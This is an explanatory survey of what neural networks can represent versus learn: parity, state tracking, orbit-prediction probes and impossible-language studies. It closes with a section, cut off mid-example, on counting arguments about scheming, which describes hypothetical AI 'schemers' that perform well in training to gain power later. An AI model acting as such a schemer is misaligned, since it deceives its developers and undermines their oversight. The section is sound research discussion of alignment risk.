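These theorems prove that suitable weights exist. Such proofs typically start from the function and construct weights to match, whereas training uses only examples and must reach the weights through many small adjustments. Bhattamishra (2026) points out in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* that a small network may compute a task even though standard training can't find that network efficiently, and that the network's existence doesn't determine how many examples are needed to learn the task. There may be too few examples to single out a good hypothesis, or finding one may be intractable even with plenty of examples.

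*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories about transformers with what transformers learned. Predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Many of the "easy" predictions rest on weights a researcher constructed by hand, which training may never find. Others mean only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

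What an architecture can represent is still some guide to what it will learn. In Bhattamishra's experiments, a trained architecture generally did well on the same tasks that it could represent with a small network.

### Parity and sensitivity

Parity, the test for an odd number of 1s, is the standard example of a function that transformers can represent but struggle to learn. A plain network can represent it with very few units. For three inputs, let the first hidden unit output 1 when at least one input is 1, the second when at least two are, and the third when all three are. Then

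parity = first unit − second unit + third unit,

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for zero, one, two and three 1s. The same pattern works for n inputs with n hidden units.

The difficulty has to do with sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of single bits whose flipping changes the output. Averaging over all 2ⁿ strings of n bits gives the average sensitivity,

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ s(x, f).

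For the majority vote on three bits, flipping one bit of 000 or 111 never changes the output, so both have sensitivity 0. Each of the other six strings has sensitivity 2, and the average is 12/8 = 1.5. Flipping any bit of any string changes its parity, so parity has sensitivity n everywhere, the highest value possible:

| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
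| First input | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 1.5 | about 8 |
| Random function (expected value) | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Parity | 3 | 101 |

### Sharp and isolated solutions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why transformers have trouble with highly sensitive functions. Attention moves information between positions by taking weighted averages over the whole string, and a single bit in a long string has little effect on an average. Without layer normalisation, and with fixed weights, flipping one of n bits changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. On long strings, the output therefore can't make the jump between answers that parity requires.

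Layer normalisation offers a way around this. It multiplies a signal by

1 / √(σ² + ε),

where σ² is the variance of the signal's components and ε is a small constant. If ε is zero and the variance is tiny, the factor is enormous, and it can magnify the faint effect of one bit into a full change of answer. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this to construct by hand a transformer that computes parity for strings of every length. They also found that training could not reach such a solution in practice.

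Hahn and Rofin prove that for any transformer that computes parity on n bits with bounded weights, the function's sensitivity forces the average squared magnification to grow at least in proportion to √(n/ln n). Going from 100 bits to 10,000 raises this lower limit about sevenfold. The same formula requires no growth for majority vote or "first input".

Strong magnification makes the solution fragile. To magnify a signal 1,000 times, its standard deviation must be about 0.001. If a small random change to the weights raises that to 0.01, the factor falls to 100, and the network loses most of its sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin measure the fragility of a transformer T with weights θ by its sharpness, the average squared change in its output when a small random vector Δ is added to the weights:

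sharpness = average of (T(θ + Δ, x) − T(θ, x))².

When answers are written as +1 and −1, the sharpness of a wide transformer that computes parity approaches at least 1 as strings get longer, however small the change to the weights. A network that always output 0, halfway between the two answers, would have an average error of 1. Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points in weight space, surrounded by much less sensitive functions.

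In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority vote and "first input", and hardly rose. Some transformers did learn parity on strings of 25 bits, and their sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Any slight deviation from the exact solution will still cause errors once the strings are long enough, which explains why transformers that learn parity at one length fail at longer ones. The theorem describes the shape of the loss in the limit of very long strings, so it doesn't prove that training must fail at a given length.

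Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, restate the result in terms of volume. They prove that, with probability 1, a wide enough transformer with random weights computes a function that has some strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length. Parity has no such strings, so the set of weights that compute it at all lengths has zero volume. A function can therefore have a prior probability of zero even though some weights compute it. This can't happen when a learner has only finitely many settings.

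The number of functions of each kind does not explain the bias. Under a random Boolean function, each of the 2ⁿ strings has sensitivity 0 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one string does, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. For random transformers, that chance is 100%.

A function with zero volume can still be learnable in practice. The theorem also excludes "first input", which has sensitivity 1 everywhere and which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues also show that if ε is above zero, as it is in ordinary software, no transformer with bounded weights can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin at all lengths. A transformer can therefore represent parity at every length only in an idealised model.

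### Parity on a hidden set of bits

In k-parity, the label is the parity of only k of the d input bits, so the learner must also work out which k bits count. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and plain fully connected networks on k-parity tasks in which half of the bits counted. In the noisy version, each label was wrong with a fixed probability.

There are 48,620 ways to choose nine of 18 bits, and each choice defines a different parity function. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each noise-free example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 20 examples, an average of 0.05 wrong candidates remain, so a learner restricted to these parities would need about 20 examples. A transformer, which can also represent many other functions, was trained on 2,400 examples. It fitted 99.3% of them but got only 53.7%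 of new strings right, where guessing would get 50%.

More data did not help by itself. Paren trained the transformer either for a fixed 10,000 steps or for a number of steps proportional to the number of examples:

| Training examples | Fixed budget: training / test accuracy | Scaled budget, steps | Scaled budget: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 3,000 | 81.7% / 49.4% |
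| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 10,000 | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 30,000 | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100,000 | 100% / 100% |

With few examples, the transformer memorised them. With 80,000 examples and the fixed budget, it didn't fit the training data. Ten times as many steps gave perfect accuracy, so this transformer can learn the parity of nine hidden bits, though an experimenter who stopped at the fixed budget might have concluded that it can't. The two budgets are identical at 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row is probably due to variation between runs.

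Within 10,000 steps, the plain networks reliably learned 16-bit tasks from 8,000 examples and 22-bit tasks from 80,000. Transformers coped better with wrong labels, which the plain networks tended to memorise, but adding bits hurt the transformers more. Paren notes that the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different learning rates and penalties, so the differences can't be attributed to architecture alone.

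Both kinds of network also showed a useful bias. On 16-bit tasks, both learned the correct parity from 8,000 examples, even though these cover only about an eighth of the possible strings and countless other functions fit them.

### Keeping a running total

A person can work out the parity of a long string by updating a running total at each bit. This is a simple case of state tracking, and a recurrent network is built to work similarly. Everything it retains about earlier items must fit in its internal state, and it applies the same update rule at every step. A transformer can access the whole string at once, so it can compute the answer in other ways, including some that work for only one length.

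In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much data each kind of network needs to learn to add a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after division by m. When m = 2, this task is parity. Using more than 190,000 training runs in total, they looked for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. They tested the networks on new sequences of the same lengths as those in training.

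The networks trained on the final answer alone, on all the running totals written out after the input, or on a running total given alongside each number. For parity with strings of mixed lengths, a six-layer transformer and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, needed these numbers of examples:

| Network and training format | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
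| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Transformer, totals after the input | 36 | 198 | 744 | about 1,000 |
| LSTM, totals after the input | 45 | 692 | 13,400 | 37,100 |
| Transformer, total beside each bit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, total beside each bit | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When the training data includes the running total at each bit, the LSTM can learn the task from two strings, because each long string contains many examples of the same update. The gap between the transformer and the LSTM widens when there are more possible totals. For remainders after division by 5, with sequences of up to 20 numbers and the running total given at each number, the transformer needed about 2 million examples and the LSTM needed 80.

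However, the transformer has the better bias when the totals come after the input. The LSTM then has to reproduce the whole calculation from a state of limited size, and it needs far more data than the transformer, which can look back at the input.

Lack of data can't explain the transformer's failure on strings of up to 20 bits, because the largest training set contained nearly all of the roughly 2.1 million such strings. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers fail to fit even their training data on parity, which points to a difficulty with optimisation. But Ebrahimi and colleagues tried the largest training set first and, if that didn't work, recorded a failure without trying smaller ones. Paren's results suggest that training on a smaller set might have succeeded within the same number of steps. Hahn and Rofin trained their transformers on strings of a single length, and some learned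 parity at 25 bits.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses at one length what it has learned at another. If Nₙ is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together, the sharing factor is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

A value well above 1 means that examples of one length help with others. A value below 1 means that it would take less data to train a separate network for each length. For remainders after division by 5 and sequences of up to ten numbers, the results were:

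| Training format | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.82 | 21.09 |
| Totals after the input | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Total beside each number | 1.12 | 4.10 |

The transformer carried over almost nothing it learned at one length to other lengths. It carried over least when the totals came after the input, the format in which it otherwise learned most easily. For parity in that format, 19 examples were enough when every string had 20 bits, but 744 were needed when lengths varied up to 20. On sequences twice as long as those in training, the transformer scored close to chance in every setting, while the LSTM with a total beside each bit computed parity perfectly.

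### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The failures in these experiments are obvious because the networks give wrong answers, but a network can also perform its training task almost perfectly without having learned the law that generated the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues demonstrated this with planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

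Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would use masses, relative positions and relative velocities to predict orbits. These quantities make up the state of the system, and the model should be able to apply them to new questions as well.

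Vafa and colleagues therefore devised an "inductive bias probe". They train an already trained model further on a small artificial dataset in which the output depends only on the state, record its predictions for new inputs, and repeat this with many datasets. Many functions of the state may fit a small dataset, so no single set of predictions is correct, but a model with the right bias should learn some function of the state each time.

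In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Each artificial dataset randomly labels every board 0 or 1, and the model trains on some of the move sequences. The probe yields two scores. The first is high if the model gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same board. The second is high if, over many datasets, the model often gives different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. Both scores are needed because a model that labelled everything 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

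The orbit model did badly on the general version of this test. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model that received the true state as input recovered Newton's law every time.

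That comparison favours the second model, which received the masses directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer could infer little about it from positions. But lacking the masses would not by itself prevent a model from learning that force falls with the square of the distance.

In Othello, about 90% of the models' top predictions were legal moves, but the probe showed only a weak bias towards the board. A transformer trained from random weights on the probe's datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the two measures, where 1 is perfect. When it was first trained on 20 million games, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right. Predicting the next move requires only enough information to determine which moves are legal, so training did little to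 make the models distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

The result could differ for another learner. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, which then recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. The probe also has a practical use, since the Othello models that scored higher on it did better when trained to answer new questions about the board.

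### Making an unlearned function learnable

Writing down the running parity after each bit, in what researchers call a scratchpad, can make parity easy for a transformer. Each step then depends only on the previous result and one more bit, so sensitivity stays low however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness remained low with a scratchpad even for strings of around 300 bits.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure of this kind of difficulty, the "globality degree". It is the smallest number of input items that, together with a count of how often each item occurs, give any useful information about the answer. For the parity of k hidden bits, where k is at most half the total, the degree is k, because knowing only k − 1 of them leaves both answers equally likely. With a scratchpad, the degree is 2 at every step.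 Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only when the degree stays constant as the input grows.

In one example, a network is given a graph that consists of either one loop of 2n points or two loops of n points, and must determine whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the network must use at least n links together to find the answer. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7. It learned easily when the training data also showed the path from one point to the next.

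With a long enough scratchpad, a transformer can compute anything that an ordinary program can compute in a reasonable (polynomial) time. But for a version of the loop task and under some technical assumptions, Abbe and colleagues proved that the scratchpad alone doesn't make the function learnable. Training also needs examples of what to write on it, because these divide the function into steps that the transformer can learn one at a time.

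The format of the scratchpad matters too. When a transformer had access to all its earlier steps, it learned the loop task for the path lengths in its training data but failed on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues then hid everything except the question and the latest step. This restriction removes functions that use the earlier steps, and it improved generalisation. Transformers trained on parity with up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. On addition tasks, one version trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could handle 18 digits, and another, with a less natural input format, was trained on up to 4 digits and could handle 26.

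A claim that a network does not learn a function applies only to a particular combination of architecture, data, training format and budget. Altabaa and colleagues found that even the way a transformer encodes each item's position strongly affects whether it generalises to longer inputs, and that different tasks need different encodings. Predictions that a network will not learn a function can also be wrong. Some of the theories the team tested implied that the majority vote would be hard for transformers, but small transformers learned it and applied it to longer strings.

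Most of these experiments used small networks that started from random weights. A large language model starts a new task with biases from earlier training, and it may already be able to break a problem into steps. Altabaa and colleagues also tested frontier language models, which behaved differently from the small transformers trained from scratch. The researchers conclude that a theory of language models has to account for data and training as well as architecture. A six-layer transformer's failure on 20-bit parity therefore does not establish a limit on what a frontier system can learn.

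## Whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones

Linguists are arguing over a version of the fourth inference, that a learner able to fit anything will learn everything equally easily. Noam Chomsky has long held that humans have innate machinery for language, a "universal grammar". Part of the evidence is that no known language uses certain simple rules, such as marking a verb as singular or plural by putting a word exactly four words after it. Linguists call languages with such rules "impossible".

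Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "unlimited" in what they can learn and "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Critics who share this view conclude that studying language models reveals little about human language.

A model is unlimited if it has the power to eventually fit either kind of language. It learns both with equal facility if its inductive bias lets it learn one kind with no more data or training than the other. A learner can have the power without the equal facility, as Learner B does in the eight-row example. In 2025, Tianyang Xu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on languages that break common patterns without being impossible. *Language Re-generation* (2026) summarises their finding that GPT-2 could ultimately learn these languages, but more slowly.

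To support the critics' conclusion, models would have to learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. A child hears a limited amount of speech, so it matters which language the child learns from that sample. A model that could also learn impossible languages with much more training might still share the preferences that lead children to real ones.

### Altered English

Chomsky and colleagues' claim relied on an experiment that Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers published in 2020. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), Mitchell and Bowers trained copies of an older type of network on English and on three altered versions of it. In one version, they cut every sentence at a random point and reversed the second part. The networks trained on altered text did nearly as well on a grammar test as the one trained on English.

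Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, repeated the idea with transformers. They trained GPT-2 small from random weights on BabyLM, a collection of English text that approximates what a child is exposed to, and on a dozen or so altered versions. Here is what some of their rules do to one sentence. The real alterations acted on tokens, but whole words are easier to read:

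| Rule | "He cleans his very messy desk" becomes |
|---|---|
| Word hop: a marker for singular or plural goes four words after the verb | He clean his very messy desk S |
| Full reversal | desk messy very his cleans He |
| Local shuffle: reorder every group of three in the same way | his He cleans desk very messy |
| Even-odd: alternate words first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very desk |
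| Shuffle by length: one arbitrary order for all six-word sentences, another for all seven-word sentences, and so on | very He desk his messy cleans |
| Random shuffle: a new order every time | messy his He desk cleans very |

Their main measure was perplexity on new sentences from the same language. For a sentence of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

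All the rules in the table except the random shuffle are reversible, so each altered sentence corresponds to exactly one original and is just as probable. The probabilities of the successive tokens multiply to the probability of the whole sentence, whatever order the tokens come in. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on the altered text as on the original, and any gap must come from the learner. The random shuffle would raise even a perfect predictor's perplexity, because a six-word sentence has 720 possible orders and no learner can predict which one it will be given.

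Kallini and colleagues trained five networks on each language. English had lower perplexity than all the shuffled languages throughout training. The random shuffle was hardest to learn, followed by the shuffles by length and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their control, and the hop languages differed only minimally from theirs.

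Overall perplexity is a poor test of word hop, however, since the marker is only one token among many. Kallini and colleagues therefore compared word hop with a control language, "no hop", that puts the same marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy desk". They measured the marker's surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that the network gives it. Compared with word hop, the control language produced lower surprisal for the marker and higher surprisal when the marker was missing.

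The word-hop networks did learn the rule, though. The researchers swapped internal signals between a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one, and found that the networks for both languages tracked the subject's number in much the same way. The control network learned to do this earlier. GPT-2 therefore has the power to learn this counting rule but is biased against it.

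### Twelve languages, then nine

English might be a special case. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that every network saw the same content. They made nine altered versions of each language by shuffling or reversing it. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every point where they measured it. In Italian, the version that swapped each pair of neighbouring tokens had a slightly lower perplexity than the real one, but the difference was not significant.

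The gaps were clearest early in training. Later, some shrank or stopped being significant, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese. Testing only the finished networks would have missed part of the bias.

Yang and colleagues also tried orders of words within noun phrases that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Every fixed order they tried had a lower perplexity than the original language, although the difference was significant only in English. Yang and colleagues suggest that this reflects the regularity of the altered text rather than a preference for unnatural languages. Real languages have exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days", and enforcing a strict order removes them, which makes the text more predictable for any learner. Unlike the shuffles, this change can't be reversed, so perplexity is no longer a clean measure of bias. A more targeted test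 compared the probabilities a network gives to the same sentence in its own word order and in the rival order. Networks trained on the real languages favored their own order more reliably than networks trained on the two orders that never occur.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026) used the same general method in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* and found no systematic preference for real languages. They applied six alterations to each of nine languages, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, and chance would give 27 on average (p = 0.892).

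| Study | Languages | Training text | Networks per version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kallini and colleagues | English | BabyLM | 5 | Altered versions harder, by very different margins |
| Yang and colleagues | 12 | About 10 million words of translated text (English count) | 3 | Real version easier in 11 languages, one near-tie in Italian |
| Ziv and colleagues | 9 | 90 million tokens of Wikipedia per language | Apparently 1 | Real version easier in 28 of 54 comparisons |

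The total of 28 combines very different results. When Ziv and colleagues swapped neighbouring tokens, the real language was easier in eight of nine cases. When they reversed whole sentences, or swapped only the first and third tokens, it was easier in two of nine. The overall p-value therefore depends on which alterations the researchers chose to include. The count also leaves out the size of each gap, and in most comparisons the two learning curves almost coincide. They report about an hour of computing time per dataset and 81 hours in total for the 81 datasets, which implies that they trained only one network on each, so chance could easily have decided the direction of the smallest gaps.

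None of this shows that GPT-2 clearly prefers real languages, since a strong preference would usually appear in a single run. Ziv and colleagues mention several differences in set-up that might explain the conflicting results, including how they divided text into tokens and their decision not to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They argue that such choices shouldn't reverse a measure of what is easy to learn. But inductive bias is a property of the whole learner, including its training procedure, so changing the procedure can change the bias. If the preference does depend on these settings, neither side can generalise from particular ways of training GPT-2 to all language models.

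Studies disagree on how hard fully reversed text is to learn. Kallini and colleagues found it about as hard as its control, and Ziv and colleagues often found it easier. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small had a higher final loss on reversed English (1.81) than on ordinary English (0.83), but the runs lasted fewer than 200 steps.

Both multilingual studies also tested whether perplexity separates all real languages from all altered ones. Yang and colleagues found a partial separation. A simple classifier given only the perplexities scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect, and real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied far more between languages than between versions of one language. Separating all real languages from all altered ones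 is a severe test because languages differ in perplexity for many reasons, so a learner could fail it even if every real language had lower perplexity than its own altered versions.

All three studies plot perplexity against training steps on a fixed body of text, so they measure how quickly a network learns rather than how much text it needs. The amount of text needed is closer to the problem a child faces. Searching for the smallest training set that works, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did for parity, would measure it directly.

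### Counting or distance

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that the comparison between word hop and its control can't settle the question, even if the measurements are right. Unlike the control, word hop has a rule that involves counting and also separates the marker from the verb. GPT-2 might have trouble with the separation alone.

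Human languages have many rules that link distant words, and linguists find it striking that these rules depend on phrases and never on counting. To turn "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "will" to the front to ask "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?" In "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark", the first "will" moves instead. No rule like "move the nth word" or "move the last 'will'" works for both sentences. The rule must move the main clause's "will".

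A fair test would therefore compare a counting rule with a phrase rule when both put the marker at a distance. Hunter suggests keeping word hop and adding a language in which the marker goes after the phrase that follows the verb, often its direct object:

| Word hop (counting) | Proposed language (phrases) |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
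| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

The counting rule is easier for a programmer to state, but the phrase rule is the kind that humans use. If GPT-2 learned the phrase rule more easily, that would be much better evidence of a human-like bias. In the paper, Hunter does not predict the result, and notes that building such a language requires some contestable decisions about grammar.

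The objection is especially serious because Kallini and colleagues themselves suspect that GPT-2's preferences come from "information locality", the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) measure this with m-local entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it. Transformers and LSTMs both had more difficulty learning languages with higher m-local entropy.

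In word hop, a predictor that uses only the last three words has no access to the verb when the marker is due, so local entropy rises even though the sentence contains the same information. Reversal hardly changes local entropy because the same words remain neighbours. A bias towards locality would therefore explain why word hop is harder than its control and why reversal makes so little difference, but it would not by itself favour rules based on phrases over rules based on counting words.

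Kallini and Potts (2025) take up the proposal in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. They ask which kinds of language model would show the asymmetry that Hunter describes, and suggest changing the architecture to see which changes bring a model's preferences closer to human ones. For instance, limiting a transformer's almost perfect memory of a long text might strengthen its preference for locality.

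### Are the hard languages just more complex?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the same results as support for Chomsky. They argue that GPT-2 struggled with only two kinds of altered English. One was the random shuffle, which has no word order to learn. The other was the shuffle by length, which amounts to a separate random language for every sentence length. Any theory would predict that many arbitrary languages are harder to learn than one. GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including the partly reversed one from Bowers and Mitchell's own experiment.

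They are right about the random shuffle, because even a perfect predictor would do worse on it. The shuffle by sentence length is less clear. Listing an arbitrary order for every length up to 30 tokens takes about 1,400 bits, far less than the information in a corpus of millions of words. By ordinary description length, then, the shuffled corpus is hardly more complex than the original. If it is much more complex for GPT-2, the difference comes from the complexity measure built into GPT-2's inductive bias. Still, almost any practical learner would probably struggle with arbitrary shuffles, so GPT-2's difficulty is weak evidence that its biases resemble human ones.

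Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some data must do badly on other data. In their view, GPT-2's failures therefore only confirm a theorem, while its successes on impossible languages refute GPT-2 as a model of human learning. But the theorems don't determine which languages will be hard for a given learner. They also count against the literal claim that language models learn all languages equally easily, since a learner that is good at English can't be equally good at every conceivable language. The remaining dispute is whether the languages that are hard for GPT-2 are the ones that humans don't acquire.

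Futrell and Mahowald, who were also among Kallini's co-authors, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every altered version was harder to learn than English, not just two. They are right about the direction of the gaps, but "almost as easily" is also a fair description of the smaller ones. Their more important reply is that a model can be informative without failing on every impossible language. They point out that humans may not fail on every impossible language either. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian.

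In defense of universal grammar, Ziv and colleagues cite scans from Musso and colleagues' study as evidence that possible and impossible languages engage different brain regions. Hunter likewise allows that people may learn a simple counting rule with abilities other than the one for language. On either account, humans can learn some impossible rules, so "impossible" can't simply mean that humans can't learn the rule. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases behind language learning may be softer and less specific to language than linguists have assumed. They argue that in large networks, the hard limits of the hypothesis space matter less than the learner's preferences among the hypotheses it contains.

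### Larger models and different starting points

The three main studies all used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These percentages show how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on its control:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
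|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word hop | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Shuffle by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Most of the gaps shrink in larger models, which Jia and colleagues see as closer to Chomsky's position than the GPT-2 results. The gap for random shuffles doesn't shrink, as expected when there is no order to learn.

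However, the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens before training on any altered text. They could use what they had learned about English words and their meanings, and only had to learn how the alteration rearranged the words. A child learning a first language has no such knowledge to draw on. The experiment shows that a large pretrained model can adapt to altered English, which is mostly evidence about its power and the bias it gained from pretraining. It doesn't show how easily a large network would learn the same language from random weights.

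Earlier training can also have the opposite effect. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that became more resistant to impossible languages after initial training on artificial sequences in which displaced items always move to the left, a pattern borrowed from theories of grammar. Experiments like these can measure a learner's bias before anyone has established what its architecture could represent. Ziv and colleagues may be right that GPT-2 lacks the biases of a human learner, but their evidence for this is 54 pairs of learning curves, not GPT-2's flexibility.

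## Counting arguments about scheming

The fifth inference goes from "most of the solutions that fit the training data have property X" to "the trained system will probably have X". It is best known from arguments about AI systems that might deceive their developers. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets out this counting argument in detail but doubts its strict form. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a system that understands how its training works and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers used ordinary methods to train a goal-directed system on long real-world tasks, and the system was somewhat more capable than a human and aware of its own situation. Carlsmith put the probability that it would be a schemer at about 25%.

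### The strict argument and the hazy one

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins in a game. Carlsmith describes four kinds of system that could earn a high reward:

| Kind of system | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode, as the developers intended |
| Misgeneralised system | Something that nearly always comes with the coins, such as round gold objects |
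| Reward seeker | The reward itself, in this episode |
| Schemer | Almost anything beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time |

An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the system to do well, which here is one game. The schemer collects coins only because a poor score might lead training to change its goal before it can act on it. The argument then has four steps:

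1. Systems that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. Schemers can earn a high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So, among the possible systems that earn a high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes scheming is a good strategy, and Carlsmith isn't sure it is. Training might keep altering the system's goal even while it collects coins, and the power might come too late or go to a successor that has a different goal.

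The argument is older than Carlsmith's report. In 2020 Mark Xu, in *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment*, compared a system that shares its developers' goal to Jesus, one that looks the goal up to Martin Luther with his Bible, and a schemer to Blaise Pascal. Anyone who believed what Pascal believed about God could become another Pascal, so there are many possible Pascals. Xu concluded that a random model that pursues the training objective is probably deceptive, and took this as the default expectation for training by SGD too. Hubinger made a similar case in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*

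Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, because step 4 follows from step 3 only if training is about equally likely to pick any of the high-scoring systems. Suppose Bob eats out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If he picks a restaurant at random, the chance that it is Chinese is 10/12, or 83%. If he picks a cuisine first and we don't know which he prefers, 33% seems more sensible. Training may likewise favour one class of system as a whole, even if other classes have more members.

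The count also leaves out how strongly training selects. Factories reliably build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates. A hundred steps could then cancel the schemers' advantage, and a very large training run may take more than a million. But this works only if training selects against schemers. If schemers and honest systems earn exactly the same reward, more steps won't change their ratio. Carlsmith's main suggestion for what might select against schemers is the extra reasoning that scheming requires, which could reduce their reward.

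Carlsmith does find one version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them all. The number of goals that would lead to a behaviour still matters. A system might also seek a high reward because it wants the laboratory's staff to get a pay rise, but Carlsmith doesn't give this possibility substantial weight, because only a very peculiar goal would lead to it. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that it appeals to him partly because the people around him already take scheming seriously.

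### A parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the same four steps to overfitting in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Among the networks that fit the training data, more overfit than generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. The conclusion is that training should produce a network that overfits.

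Their example is addition with numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

A training set of 992 solved problems fixes the answers for 992 pairs and leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

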